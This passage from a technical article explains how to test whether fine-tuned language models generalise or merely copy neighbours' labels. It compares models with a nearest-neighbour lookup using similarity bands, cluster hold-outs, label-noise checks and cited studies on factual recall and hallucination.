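The language models improve on the lookup's accuracy when the neighbours disagree, but are less accurate than the lookup when they agree. Narnoli and Surdeanu also found that on AG News items whose retrieved examples all shared a label, GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer as the lookup 99.4% of the time. The models in both comparisons worked from examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning on the task, but the results suggest which items to examine when testing fine-tuned models. Items whose neighbours all have the correct label are uninformative, because almost any method gets them right. Items whose neighbours all have the same wrong label are the strictest test of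 whether a model copies its neighbours' labels, but they are rare, and the items' own recorded labels are often suspect.

### Bad labels among the mismatch items

The main objection to this breakdown is that many mismatch items involve an unreliable label. Kambhatla and colleagues read 100 lookup failures and found that in most of them, one of the two labels was ambiguous or wrong. They suggest this may explain the model's lower accuracy on mismatch items.

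Wrong labels in the test set could explain the whole gap on AG News. Suppose a model really gets 98.4% of both groups right, but 29% of the mismatch items are mislabelled. Its measured accuracy on those items would be about 0.71 × 98.4%, or 70%, which is roughly the observed figure. Only 3% of the whole test set would need to be mislabelled.

The objection is weaker for MNLI, where RoBERTa-large gave the recorded label on 88% of the mismatch items. At most 12% can therefore have labels that a good model would not predict. Also, if the wrong label is the training neighbour's rather than the test item's, repeating it on the test item is good evidence that the model is copying.

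The shop can fix this directly by relabelling. It draws 100 match and 100 mismatch messages, mixes them, and has two people label them without seeing the old label, the neighbour or the model's answer. It keeps the messages on which the two people agree, uses their label as the true one, and recomputes which messages are matches. Checking only the mismatch messages would bias the comparison by removing errors from one group and leaving them in the other.

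An easier check uses a model that has never seen the shop's labels. If that model scores 80% on match items and 60% on mismatch items, about 20 points of the fine-tuned model's gap come from the mismatch items being harder or worse labelled. If the fine-tuned model's gap is 40 points, the other 20 are probably related to the training labels. Counting identical training texts with different labels is also a quick way to estimate how consistent the labelling was. Mishra and colleagues found forty such texts among the 4,710 training articles in their protest collection.

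### Bands of similarity

To measure how close a test item is to the training set as a whole, Kambhatla and colleagues define a score they call InsSim. It is the mean cosine similarity between the item $x$ and its five nearest training examples:

$$\text{InsSim}(x)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i\in N_5(x)}\cos(x,x_i)$$

If the five similarities are 0.82, 0.78, 0.75, 0.71 and 0.69, the score is 0.75. The shop would calculate this score for every test message, sort the messages by score and divide the list into bands of equal size. Fixed cut-offs are a poor choice because the score depends on the size of the training set. On AG News, the average score was 0.55 with 1,000 training examples and 0.75 with the full set.

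A paper should report accuracy separately for match and mismatch items within each similarity band. Close neighbours are more likely to have the right label, so the closest band usually has the highest proportion of match items. Overall accuracy would then rise with similarity even if similarity made no difference within either group.

Within each group, Kambhatla and colleagues compared the lowest-scoring 30% of items with the highest-scoring 30%. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

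| Dataset | Mismatch, least similar | Mismatch, most similar | Match, least similar | Match, most similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 89.4 | 86.4 | 92.5 | 93.3 |
| ANLI | 60.3 | 49.2 | 63.5 | 67.2 |
| AG News | 73.2 | 65.5 | 98.2 | 98.5 |
| IMDb | 86.8 | 92.3 | 95.7 | 97.9 |

On MNLI, the model was slightly more accurate on items closer to the training set when the neighbour's label was right, and less accurate when it was wrong. If similar items were simply easier, accuracy would have risen in both groups. The pattern would arise if the model tended to predict the labels of similar training examples, and did so more often when they were closer. Kambhatla and colleagues call this "over-generalization from the nearest training example". With about 1,600 items in each band, the three-point drop on mismatch items is unlikely to be due to chance. The drop on ANLI is much larger.

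Labelling errors could be the explanation here too. Two nearly identical texts seldom deserve different labels, so if their labels differ, one is quite likely to be wrong. The closest mismatch items may therefore have the most labelling errors. They may also be hard even when correctly labelled, since changing one word in an MNLI statement can reverse the answer. Checking which wrong label the model gives helps to distinguish these explanations from copying. MNLI has three labels, so random mistakes would match the neighbour's label half the time, and a much higher rate would suggest copying.

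On IMDb, the model did better on mismatch items that were closer to the training set, so these results show no sign that close neighbours made it more likely to predict their labels. The improvement was smaller on TweetEval, and performance hardly changed on SST-2.

### Flat and falling curves

With five or more bands, the shop can plot accuracy against similarity. A flat curve for the model suggests that it does not depend on having seen similar messages, but only if the lookup's accuracy falls as similarity decreases. If both curves are flat, the score probably measures a kind of similarity that has little to do with the label.

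A band of high-similarity items may contain few training examples that could have helped the model. Spiesberger and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on semantic duplicates of test problems raised its scores, but fine-tuning on non-duplicate texts with high cosine similarity to the problems did not.

*Decomposing the Generalization Gap in PROTAC Activity Prediction* (2026) shows performance falling steadily as test molecules become less similar to training molecules. The study covers drug molecules that mark proteins for destruction, and it uses a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, rather than a language model. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen active molecule above a randomly chosen inactive one, so guessing scores 0.5. As they lowered the highest similarity allowed between training and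 test molecules from 0.95 to 0.50, AUROC fell from 0.898 to 0.652. An ordinary random split scored 0.902 because most of its test molecules had a close relative in the training set.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, ran a similar test on language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on the 2,000 problems closest to the centre of one cluster, using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of supplying them. They then measured each model's gain over its untuned version in five bands of increasing distance from that centre. The larger model's gains were 7.25, 6.5, 5, 1.25 and −2.5 points, from the nearest band to the farthest, and the smaller model's gains also fell from each band to the next.

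Gain is a better measure than accuracy because distant problems may be harder for any model, and subtracting the untuned model's score removes much of that difference. A gain that falls with distance doesn't prove copying, since the model may have learned a method that works for only some kinds of problem. Comparing the model with the lookup in each similarity band is more informative. If the model loses its advantage over the lookup only where both are close to chance, it probably relies on little beyond resemblance. If it stays well ahead in distant bands, it has learned something that remains useful at greater distances than the neighbours' labels do.

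### Keeping only items that training could not have given away

Hartill, Bensemann and colleagues (2023), in *Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?*, looked only at test questions that differed most from the training examples. They trained one version of BART, an older and fairly small language model, on a mixture of question-answering datasets, and a second version on the same mixture plus two artificial datasets that teach simple reasoning with numbers. The second version did better on DROP, a test of numerical reasoning over passages. The improvement might have come from better reasoning, or from new training examples that happened to resemble DROP questions.

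To separate the two, they scored every pair of test and training items on the similarity of both the questions and the answers:

$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{\cos(\text{questions})+\cos(\text{answers})}{2}$$

They kept test items whose highest score was below 60, a threshold they chose by reading the closest remaining pairs. They also dropped any item whose answer shared a word with the answer of its most similar training item. They call the remaining items "unmemorisable". There were 652 of these among the 3,277 items in DROP and 197 among the 1,688 in ROPES, a test of reasoning about cause and effect.

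On these items, the extra training raised the score on DROP from 41.7 to 45.5 (a relative gain of 9.0%, compared with 15.7% on all items) and on ROPES from 41.9 to 52.6 (25.7%, compared with 26.1%). Copying answers from similar training questions is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gain on ROPES, and for much of the gain on DROP. Hartill and colleagues compared both models on the same items, so the result does not depend on whether those items are easier or harder than the rest. Both models also started from the same pretrained BART, so what it learned in pretraining matters little.

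The filter is designed to catch copying that raises a model's test score. Its similarity score includes the answer, so a test question can pass the filter even if a very similar training question has a different answer. Copying that answer would lower the test score, and the mismatch breakdown is used to look for this effect. Hartill and colleagues mention earlier work in which removing near-duplicate training questions improved results on test questions that shared words with them but had different answers.

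### Failures that follow a cluster

A model may do well in every similarity band and still fail on one kind of message. To find such failures, the shop can cluster its test messages by embedding and score each cluster. The usual method is k-means, where k is the number of clusters, not neighbours. It places k centres among the embeddings, assigns each message to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its messages' embeddings, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. Someone then reads a few messages from the worst-scoring clusters to see what they have in common.

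They may share a style rather than a topic. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studies how the separate datasets, or chunks, that developers combine in post-training can teach an assistant things nobody intended. Much of its evidence comes from Tülu 3, an assistant whose training data is public. About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples ask when a person invented something they did not invent, and the correct response denies the claim. Tülu 3 also learned to deny true claims in questions of the same form, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

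Murray and colleagues then retrained the model with different amounts of this data. Removing the denials made it reject fewer true claims, and so did adding examples in which the claim was true. This is strong evidence that the data caused the behaviour, but it is less clear that the model was "copying". It may have learned a rule that questions of this form call for a denial, which is a bad rule but goes beyond repeating the answer to one similar question.

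Other cases depended on features that a general embedding might barely capture. In Tülu 3's training data, the word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times, 85% of them in a single programming dataset, and the model sometimes answered formally worded requests with unwanted code. A mathematics dataset in the same training data often combined LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, with calls to a software tool that the finished model could not use. When the researchers added LaTeX to mathematics questions without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 called the tool 50% more often and its accuracy fell.

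To trace such failures, they had a language model describe each training prompt and response in short phrases, such as "uses formal vocabulary", and grouped the prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters. For a bad response, they found the 1,000 most similar response descriptions in the training data and counted which prompt features appeared with them most often. The shop could more simply group messages by length, language, tone or the form they came through, as well as by embedding. If most long, formal messages in the training set were about billing, a formal delivery complaint would be a good test item.

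### Holding a cluster out of training

Scoring clusters separately shows where the model does badly, but the training set usually contains messages from every cluster. A stricter test is to remove whole clusters from training. Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, did this for hate speech detection with four BERT-family models and posts from Reddit, Twitter and Gab. Their procedure has six steps.

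1. Set aside 10% of the posts at random as an independent test set.
2. Fine-tune a model on the task and take each remaining post's embedding from its final layer, compressed to 50 numbers in the version they analyse most closely.
3. Group the posts with k-means, trying between 3 and 50 clusters.
4. Move whole clusters into a new test set until it holds 10% of the posts, with each label as common as in the training set. In the harder version, start with the cluster farthest from the others and add its nearest neighbours, then add single posts to reach the right size.
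5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the rest, and compare its score on the new test set with the score from an ordinary random split.
6. Test the same model on the independent posts. If it does normally there, the training set was still good enough to teach the task.

With random splits, all four models had an F1 score of about 82% for the hate category on the Reddit posts. In the harder version of the split, most scores were between 0 and 25%. On the second dataset, which has three labels, scores fell to chance or below, although the models did about as well as usual on the independent posts. A split made with one model was also hard for the other three.

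No simple property of the posts explained these failures. On one dataset, performance dropped more when the training and test sets shared fewer words. On the other, the drop had no clear relation to shared words but was larger when the training set was missing more categories of hateful keywords. Splits based on embeddings from before fine-tuning were much easier, so the models could apparently cope when groups of generally similar posts were missing from the training set.

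Losing similar training examples may not explain the whole collapse. In a map of one of these splits, the held-out posts lie between the hateful and the normal ones, with their labels mixed together. The final layer of a fine-tuned model tends to separate texts by label, so a region with mixed labels may contain the posts that were hardest for the model to classify. The model might score poorly on those posts even if the rest of their cluster were in the training set. The shop should check this by scoring the same messages twice, once with their whole cluster held out and once with only the message itself held out. The difference between the two scores is the effect of losing the rest of the cluster. Züfle and colleagues warn that their splits probably underestimate performance in real use.

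Natural groups are often easier to interpret than k-means clusters. *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning* (2025) tests whether models with about 8 billion parameters learn sentence patterns. For each pattern, the training and test sets share no verbs, so a model cannot succeed by remembering particular verbs from training. The shop could similarly hold out a product line, a month or all messages from certain customers.

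Groups like these can also reveal overlap that similarity scores miss. Performance hardly changed when Mishra and colleagues removed retrieved examples with a similarity of 0.85 or more, but F1 fell by 4 to 7 points when they removed every example from the same party manifesto as the sentence to be labelled. Sentences from the same manifesto evidently help to label one another even when they aren't near-copies.

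One held-out group is not enough to judge a model. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a small language model to predict how people answer survey questions, and found that transfer to new topics depended on how closely those topics were related to the training topics. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, compared results across several test sets that differed from the training data. After accounting for performance on ordinary test data, they found that better results on one of these sets could go with better or worse results on another, depending on the model. The shop should therefore hold out several clusters in turn and report all the results. If the model fails on every cluster, it probably needs examples of each kind of message. If it fails on only one, the shop should first check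 whether that cluster follows a different rule, such as a warranty policy for a single product.

### How small cells mislead

Each further split leaves fewer items in each cell. Dividing the shop's 320 mismatch messages into five bands leaves 64 per band, so an accuracy of 60% has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points either way. Dividing each band by the four labels leaves 16 messages per cell and a margin of 24 points. In a table with 20 such cells, about one will look unusual by chance alone, and people will notice it.

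Each band in Chen and colleagues' experiment had 80 problems, so the larger model's loss of 2.5 points in the farthest band is only two problems, which is weak evidence that training made the model worse on distant problems. The downward trend is more convincing, since five unrelated numbers would fall in exactly that order only once in 120 times. Hartill and colleagues also had a small sample for a modified version of DROP. The relative gain was 9.6%, compared with 9.0% on DROP itself, but there were only 110 suitable items and the result was not statistically significant.

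The shop can reduce the problem by choosing the bands and clusters before it looks at the results, and by merging cells that are too small. It can also avoid bands altogether by fitting one logistic regression to all the messages:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_1 m+\beta_2 s+\beta_3\,m s$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model is right, $s$ is the similarity score, and $m$ is 1 for match items and 0 for mismatch items. Similarity changes the log-odds of a right answer by $\beta_2$ per unit on mismatch items and by $\beta_2+\beta_3$ on match items. If the model copies from close neighbours, $\beta_2$ should be negative and $\beta_2+\beta_3$ positive. Adding the true label and the message's length to the regression helps control for differences in these between close and distant messages.

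## When the answer is a fact rather than a feature of the text

Suppose the shop fine-tunes a model to answer questions like "Which warehouse stocks the X200?", using 2,000 products for training and 500 others for testing. If staff put each product wherever there was room, the training answers carry no information about the other 500. The model can then get a test question right only by luck or because the fact was in its earlier training data, so a tie with the lookup would not show a fault in the model.

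### Why one fact seldom implies another

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a definition of arbitrary facts that makes this precise. Each question $c$ has a set of possible answers, $R_c$. Chance picks one of them as the correct answer, with equal probability for each and without regard to the answers to other questions. A method that has seen only other questions can then do no better than guess:

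$$\Pr(\text{right answer to } c)=\frac{1}{|R_c|}$$

If a person's birthday is not in the training data, both the lookup and the best possible language model have a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it. Spelling is different because it follows patterns, so examples of some words help with others. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) similarly contrasts arbitrary facts with systematic ones, such as the results of calculations. Examples of addition can teach a model to add numbers that never appeared together in training.

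Most real facts are less arbitrary than birthdays. You can sometimes guess a person's country from their surname, and some answers come up often, so a model or a lookup can do somewhat better than chance on new questions.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, studied a task made up almost entirely of arbitrary facts. The Gene Ontology, a catalogue of biological terms, gives each term an identifier, such as GO:0005739 for "mitochondrion". They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 400 of these pairs and tested it on 379 others that it had got wrong before training. Only 22 of the 379 (5.8%) became correct at any point during 20 passes through the training data. Nearly all the improvement was on terms for which the untuned model had produced the right identifier at least once in 50 attempts. The training method worked, since the model learned 71.9% of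 the 800 pairs it trained on from a similar catalogue.

A lookup would get none of the 379 right, because no two terms share an identifier. The model therefore beats the lookup, but mostly on facts it had partly learned before fine-tuning.

### Repeated questions, repeated answers and new ones

Lewis and colleagues made the fullest comparison of fine-tuned models with a lookup on factual questions. They used three datasets whose makers had split the questions at random into training and test sets.

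| Dataset | Where the questions came from | Training questions | Test answers also in training set | Test questions repeated in training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Google searches | 79,168 | 63.6% | 32.5% |
| TriviaQA | trivia websites | 78,785 | 71.7% | 33.6% |
| WebQuestions | a search engine | 3,778 | 57.9% | 27.5% |

A program could find the repeated answers, but people had to identify the repeated questions. The researchers drew 1,000 test questions from each dataset. For each one, annotators read up to 50 training questions with similar answers and marked any that had the same meaning and the same answer. When two annotators checked the same 100 items, they agreed on 93%.

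None of the repeats is word for word. For example, the test question "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" appears in the training data as "who does max voice in a goofy movie". In a sample of 100 such pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two. Matching the questions required some skill at recognising paraphrases in 14 pairs, and more understanding than that in the other 5.

The annotations sort the test questions into three groups. On Natural Questions, about 32% repeat a training question, another 31% are new questions whose answer appears in the training set, and 36% have neither kind of overlap. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

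| Method | All questions | Repeated question | Repeated answer only | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, fine-tuned | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Lookup with embeddings | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Lookup with TF-IDF | 22.2 | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 |
| T5-11B, fine-tuned | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| RAG (BART with Wikipedia passages) | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |

BART is the older, fairly small model that Hartill and colleagues also used. T5-11B has 11 billion parameters and was given extra pretraining to help it answer factual questions. Both had to answer from the question alone. The embedding lookup used embeddings from a system trained to find Wikipedia passages that answer a question, so the embeddings are not fully general. The TF-IDF lookup needed no training and still scored 22.2%.

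The lookup scores zero in the last column by definition, because it can only return answers from the training set. In the middle group, it is right when the most similar training question happens to have the same answer, which is rare.

BART's total is almost the same as the lookup's. That alone would be weak evidence, but BART also does well and badly in the same groups, which makes the evidence strong. Given the sizes of the groups, about 86% of its correct answers are to repeated questions. Although BART could generate any answer, it correctly answered only about three of the roughly 360 questions without overlap. If it had been answering the repeated questions from facts learned in pretraining, it should have got more of the others right too. The questions without overlap do tend to have rarer answers, but the T5 and RAG results show that they can be answered.

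The results on the other datasets are similar. On TriviaQA, BART scored 26.7% and the embedding lookup 28.9%. On WebQuestions, BART scored 27.4% and the lookup 26.4%. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) found that 88.5% of BART's outputs on WebQuestions were answers from the training set, although only 59.3% of the correct answers to the questions were. BART answered 609 questions correctly, and all but five of those answers came from the training set. The other five combined words from training answers with words from the question.

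T5-11B's ten-point lead over the lookup is harder to interpret. About a quarter of it comes from repeated questions, where T5 was better at storing the answers or recognising the rewording, and the rest comes from new questions. T5 correctly answers 9.4% of the questions without overlap. It can't have copied these answers from the training set, though it may have seen a few in the dataset's development questions, which it also trained on. But T5 could have learned those answers in pretraining, in which case fine-tuning may have taught it little more than to reply with a short answer.

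RAG, which retrieves passages from Wikipedia and gives them to BART along with the question, answers 24.8% of the questions without overlap, compared with 0.8% for BART alone. BART could therefore learn to answer new questions when it had a text to find the answer in. It tied with the lookup because, without such a text, it had neither the fact nor any rule for working it out.

### What later work found

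These results come from models from 2020 or earlier. Current models are much larger and store far more facts, so they would probably beat the lookup on Natural Questions by a wide margin even without fine-tuning.

*Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering* (Liu, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) divided the new questions further. T5-11B, which answers without retrieved passages, got 17.5% right when the question recombined names and phrases from several training questions, and 12.6% when it included a name absent from the training questions. FiD, another system that reads retrieved passages, did better on the unfamiliar names (47.7%) than on the recombined questions (40.0%).

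Liu and colleagues also report that 63% of T5's answers to recombined questions, and 53% of its answers about new names, occur in the training data. They take this as evidence that the model often falls back on superficially similar training questions. But according to Lewis and colleagues' figures, about 46% of the correct answers to non-repeated questions also occur in the training data, so even a perfect model would often give an answer found there.

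Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, used a larger model, PaLM 2-S, and facts such as who founded an organisation. No test fact appeared in the fine-tuning set. They sorted the facts by how reliably the untuned model could already answer them (the next section covers the method). They fine-tuned separate copies on different sorts of fact and stopped training each at its best point. Every copy correctly answered 95% to 99% of the test facts that the untuned model always got right. No copy correctly answered more than 2% of those that the untuned model never got right, and training for much longer raised this only to 3.2%.

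### Misreading a win and misreading a tie

Beating the lookup doesn't prove that a model learned the task from its fine-tuning examples. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model only on facts that the untuned model did not know, and that copy still answered 95.6% of the well-known test facts correctly. A lookup built from the same training examples would have done far worse, but the model's lead would have come from pretraining.

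A fine-tuned model's lead over a lookup can shrink even when the model has learned more. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They describe their facts as isolated from one another, so that generalisation between them is unlikely. A small Qwen 2.5 model fine-tuned on 8,000 facts that it already knew answered 95.8% of other well-known facts correctly. A second model, trained on the same facts plus 8,000 unknown ones, learned 94.6% of the unknown facts but answered only 78.0% of the other well-known facts correctly. It had learned more from fine-tuning, but its lead over a lookup would have been smaller because it had forgotten facts it knew before.

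The opposite error is to treat a tie as proof that the model failed to learn or can only copy. On facts that PaLM 2-S did not know, its fine-tuned versions scored about as badly as a lookup would, but they had no way to work out the answers. A tie on MNLI, however, would be a failure, because people can tell from the two statements alone whether one follows from the other, so there is a skill to learn.

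A tie still matters to someone deciding whether to use the model. If the shop's warehouse model only matches the lookup, the shop may as well use the lookup or, better still, its stock database. But the tie doesn't mean the same model would do badly at sorting complaints.

### Knowing a fact and recognising the question

Fine-tuning on facts can still teach a general skill, matching questions to the facts that answer them. A model might store every product's warehouse in the form "X200: Leeds" but fail to answer "Where do you keep the X200?" Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, separated these two abilities by training models in two phases.

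The researchers invented 100 pairs of names for each of five relations: author, capital, place of education, genre and mother. They first trained the model to memorise each pair joined by a meaningless marker, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", over 20 passes through the data. They then fine-tuned it on some of the same pairs, phrased as ordinary questions such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" Because the pairs were invented, the model could not have learned the answers in pretraining.

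After the first phase, their main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered 36% of ordinarily worded questions correctly. One more pass over 50 pairs per relation, all in a single wording, raised this to 76% on ten wordings it had not trained on. The improvement also extended to the 50 pairs left out of the second phase. For these pairs, the average probability of the correct answer rose from 0.18 to 0.79 in the training wording, but only from 0 to 0.17 in unfamiliar wordings, so the model often ranked the right answer first but with low confidence. The model did not give the memorised answers to unrelated questions, which suggests that it had linked the marker to a meaning.

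The results for the author relation show how much depends on learning the facts thoroughly first.

| Passes in the first phase | Pairs recalled with the marker | Pairs used in the second phase | Correct on new wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 50 | 35% |
| 6 | 100% | 50 | 89% |
| 20 | 100% | 50 | 98% |
| 20 | 100% | 1 | 76% |

In the last row, the model saw one pair, in one wording, eight times, and could then answer most questions about the other 99. Wu and colleagues found large improvements from the second phase in all eight models they tried, which had 1 to 14 billion parameters. The main model could also answer in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese.

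A lookup built from the second phase alone would have one training pair, so it could return only one answer. The model would easily beat it, and someone who didn't know about the first phase might conclude that the model had worked out 99 facts from one example. A lookup built from both phases could find "Gene Finley" among the memorised pairs and return the right answer. The model had memorised the facts, though it did generalise across wordings. The same problem arises in ordinary fine-tuning on factual questions, where pretraining is the first phase, but a lookup over all the pretraining data would be hard to build.

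Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, show that a model can completely lack the ability to recognise a question. They first trained two copies of a small model on a set of capitals, one copy on five formats and the other only on statements. They then trained both on the same 1,000 invented capitals, all written as "The capital of X is Y". Both could complete the statement for over 99% of the new facts. With the prompt "- Capital of X:", which neither had trained on, the first copy got 97.7% right and the second got none.

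The earlier training helped even when it used wrong capitals or was about currencies, so the copy had learned something about formats that did not depend on particular facts. But it did not help with every format. With "X capital:", the better copy still scored only 23%.

A fine-tuned model can therefore lose to the lookup on reworded training questions even though it has stored every answer. The shop can check for this by asking the training questions in both their original wording and a new one. If the model succeeds only with the original wording, the training questions need more variety, and adding more facts in the same format will not help.

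Using a fact is even harder than recognising a question about it. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) taught six models biomedical and academic facts they did not know. In one example, the models learned that the protein IGFBP3 is found in embryos and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. They then had to say which drug targets the proteins found in embryos. The models recalled at least 97% of the single facts but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of the two-step questions.

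Copying a model's internal representation of the starting item from one layer to another made it answer two to six times as many two-step questions correctly. This is an upper limit, since the researchers picked the layers that worked best, but it suggests that the model often had the facts and did not combine them. A lookup might get the mecasermin question right, because one of the two training questions has that answer. If the lookup did better than the model here, the model could still have learned the facts.

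Wu and colleagues' models had similar trouble. Their accuracy on two-step questions was 14% without rote learning, stayed there after 5, 10 or 15 passes of it, and rose to 36% after 20. Accuracy was 95% when the prompt contained both facts. Because rote learning raised accuracy only at the last setting, the result is weak evidence that it helps with reasoning.

The form of the test also matters. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that models learn to recall a fact and to recognise it as correct at different points in training. A model could therefore beat the lookup on multiple-choice questions but tie with it on questions that require a written answer.

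### Placing a task between the two poles

Medical exam questions show why it is hard to call a whole task "knowledge-heavy". *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the questions in 11 biomedical test sets by whether they mainly need recall or reasoning. One recall question asks which element causes a kind of poisoning in livestock. A reasoning question describes a mechanic who becomes short of breath while repairing a farm machine, with contracted pupils and wheezing, and asks for the best treatment. To answer it, a doctor has to infer poisoning from the circumstances and symptoms, then recall how to treat it.

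Thapa and colleagues fine-tuned a small classifier on questions that experts had labelled, and it put only 32.8% of the questions in the reasoning group. It agreed with the experts' labels on 81% of 100 held-out questions. The boundary is evidently blurred, since a medical expert who labelled the same questions agreed on 79%. A classifier that used only the number of words agreed on 72%, so part of the distinction is that reasoning questions are longer.

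Reasoning questions cannot always be answered from features of the text alone. The mechanic's case, for example, requires both inference and medical facts that the question does not contain. When comparing a model with a lookup, it is better to ask separately what the input leaves out and whether the training examples could supply it.

1. Give a few dozen test items to a careful person with no special knowledge of the subject. If they can answer from the input and an explanation of the labels, the task is close to the feature-driven pole.
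2. Add the relevant facts to the input and see how far the model improves. Wikipedia passages raised BART from 26.5% to 44.5% on Natural Questions. A small improvement is ambiguous, because the model may already have known the facts.
3. Count how many test answers occur in the training set. This is the most that any lookup could score. If the figure is low, beating the lookup is easy and means little.

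The table applies this to some of the tasks discussed so far.

| Task | What the input leaves out | What a lead over the lookup may reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Tone of a film review | almost nothing | features of the text that the neighbour's label did not supply |
| "Is my X200 still covered?" | the shop's warranty terms | a better reading of the message, or terms learned from other training messages |
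| The mechanic's treatment | medical facts | inference, facts from pretraining, or both |
| Natural Questions without a passage | the answer | mainly facts from pretraining |
| Gene Ontology identifiers | the answer, and any rule for finding it | almost entirely facts from pretraining |

Models can also memorise the dataset in mixed tasks. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications*, removed answer options from the training questions of MedQA, a medical exam dataset, and checked whether models could restore them. The open model gpt-oss-20B restored 14.2% exactly before fine-tuning, so some options were easy to guess or already familiar. It restored 18.8% afterwards. The increase is small, but it suggests that the model memorised details of particular questions during fine-tuning, along with any medicine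 it learned.

For a mixed task, the shop should label each test item by whether the answer is in the message, then compare the model with the lookup separately for each kind. Two people should label the items, since even the medical experts disagreed on about a fifth of the questions. If most of the model's lead comes from messages that depend on warranty terms, the shop should check which of those terms the untuned model could already produce.

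## Separating what fine-tuning taught from what the model already knew

Narnoli and Surdeanu found that GPT-4o-mini correctly labelled 92% of film-review sentences from SST-2, whether its prompt contained one labelled example or 30. Their lookup scored at most 73% on the same sentences. They did not fine-tune the model on SST-2. If they had, and had compared the result only with the lookup, the 19-point lead would have looked like something the model learned from the training set, even though it could do the task before fine-tuning.

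To find out what the model brought with it, the shop has to test the same model without fine-tuning.

### Two more predictors

The shop should run the untuned model on its test messages with two different prompts. The first contains the message, the four category names and a one-line description of each category, but no labelled examples. The second also includes the training messages that the lookup found for that test message, with their labels, so the untuned model and the lookup work from the same neighbours.

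| Comparison | What can cause a gap |
|---|---|
| Untuned model with neighbours, against the lookup | the model's reading of the texts, and anything it already knew about the task |
| Untuned model with neighbours, against the same model without them | the neighbours' labels, and whatever any labelled example would reveal about the task |
| Fine-tuned model, against the untuned model without neighbours | everything that fine-tuning changed, including stored labels, staff conventions and the format of answers |
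| Fine-tuned model, against the untuned model with neighbours | training on the whole set instead of reading a few items from it |

These comparisons are most useful when made message by message. The lookup got 320 messages wrong, and Model B, one of the shop's two fine-tuned models, got 200 of those right. Suppose the untuned model without examples gets 180 of the 320 right, including 150 that B also gets right. Fine-tuning would then have corrected 50 of the untuned model's errors and introduced 30 new ones. The untuned model would already score 56% on these messages, so most of B's 62.5% couldn't be credited to generalisation learned from the shop's data.

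Model A got only 40 of the 320 messages right, so it must have got wrong at least 140 that the untuned model got right. This strengthens the case that A copies labels, because the model could classify those messages correctly before fine-tuning. But A could still have learned a bad rule from the staff's labelling habits.

A careless prompt lowers the untuned model's score, which makes fine-tuning seem to have taught more than it did. When Mishra and colleagues gave Mistral-7B labelled examples but no list of the possible labels, about 16% of its answers on sentences from party manifestos were not valid labels. With the list, the figure was under 5%. Restricting the model's output to valid labels prevents such answers.

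Before fine-tuning, a BERT-family classifier's predictions are meaningless because its output layer starts with random weights. To test what the model learned in pretraining, researchers can rephrase the task as filling in a blank, or train only the output layer and keep the rest of the model unchanged.

### Overruling the neighbours' vote

Wang, Nie and colleagues compared their distance-weighted lookup with four untuned open language models that used the same neighbours. They used 19 tables from fields such as medicine, finance and software engineering. Each model read the eight nearest training rows and their labels as text, nearest first, and had to reply with a single number standing for a category.

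The lookup was right on 85.5% of test rows on average. The best language model, Gemma3-27B, was right on 85.3%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The other three did significantly worse than the lookup.

The researchers call a test row a beneficial override when the model is right and the lookup is wrong, and a harmful override in the reverse case. Subtracting the harmful rate from the beneficial rate gives the accuracy gap between the model and the lookup, as in the shop's four cells. The table gives each model's average rates over the 19 datasets, as percentages of all test rows.

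| Model | Beneficial overrides | Harmful overrides | Gap to the lookup, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 3.2 | 3.4 | −0.2 |
| Gemma3-12B | 3.7 | 5.6 | −1.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.7 | 5.6 | −2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.6 | 7.2 | −3.5 |

All four models corrected the lookup about equally often. The better models were better because they less often overruled a vote that was right.

The rates varied widely between datasets. On a diabetes dataset, the models were right where the lookup was wrong on 8% to 12% of rows, and wrong where the lookup was right on 13% to 23%. On a dataset that grades cars, the same rates for Gemma3-27B were 5.6% and 2.7%, so its accuracy was 93.1%, compared with 90.2% for the lookup.

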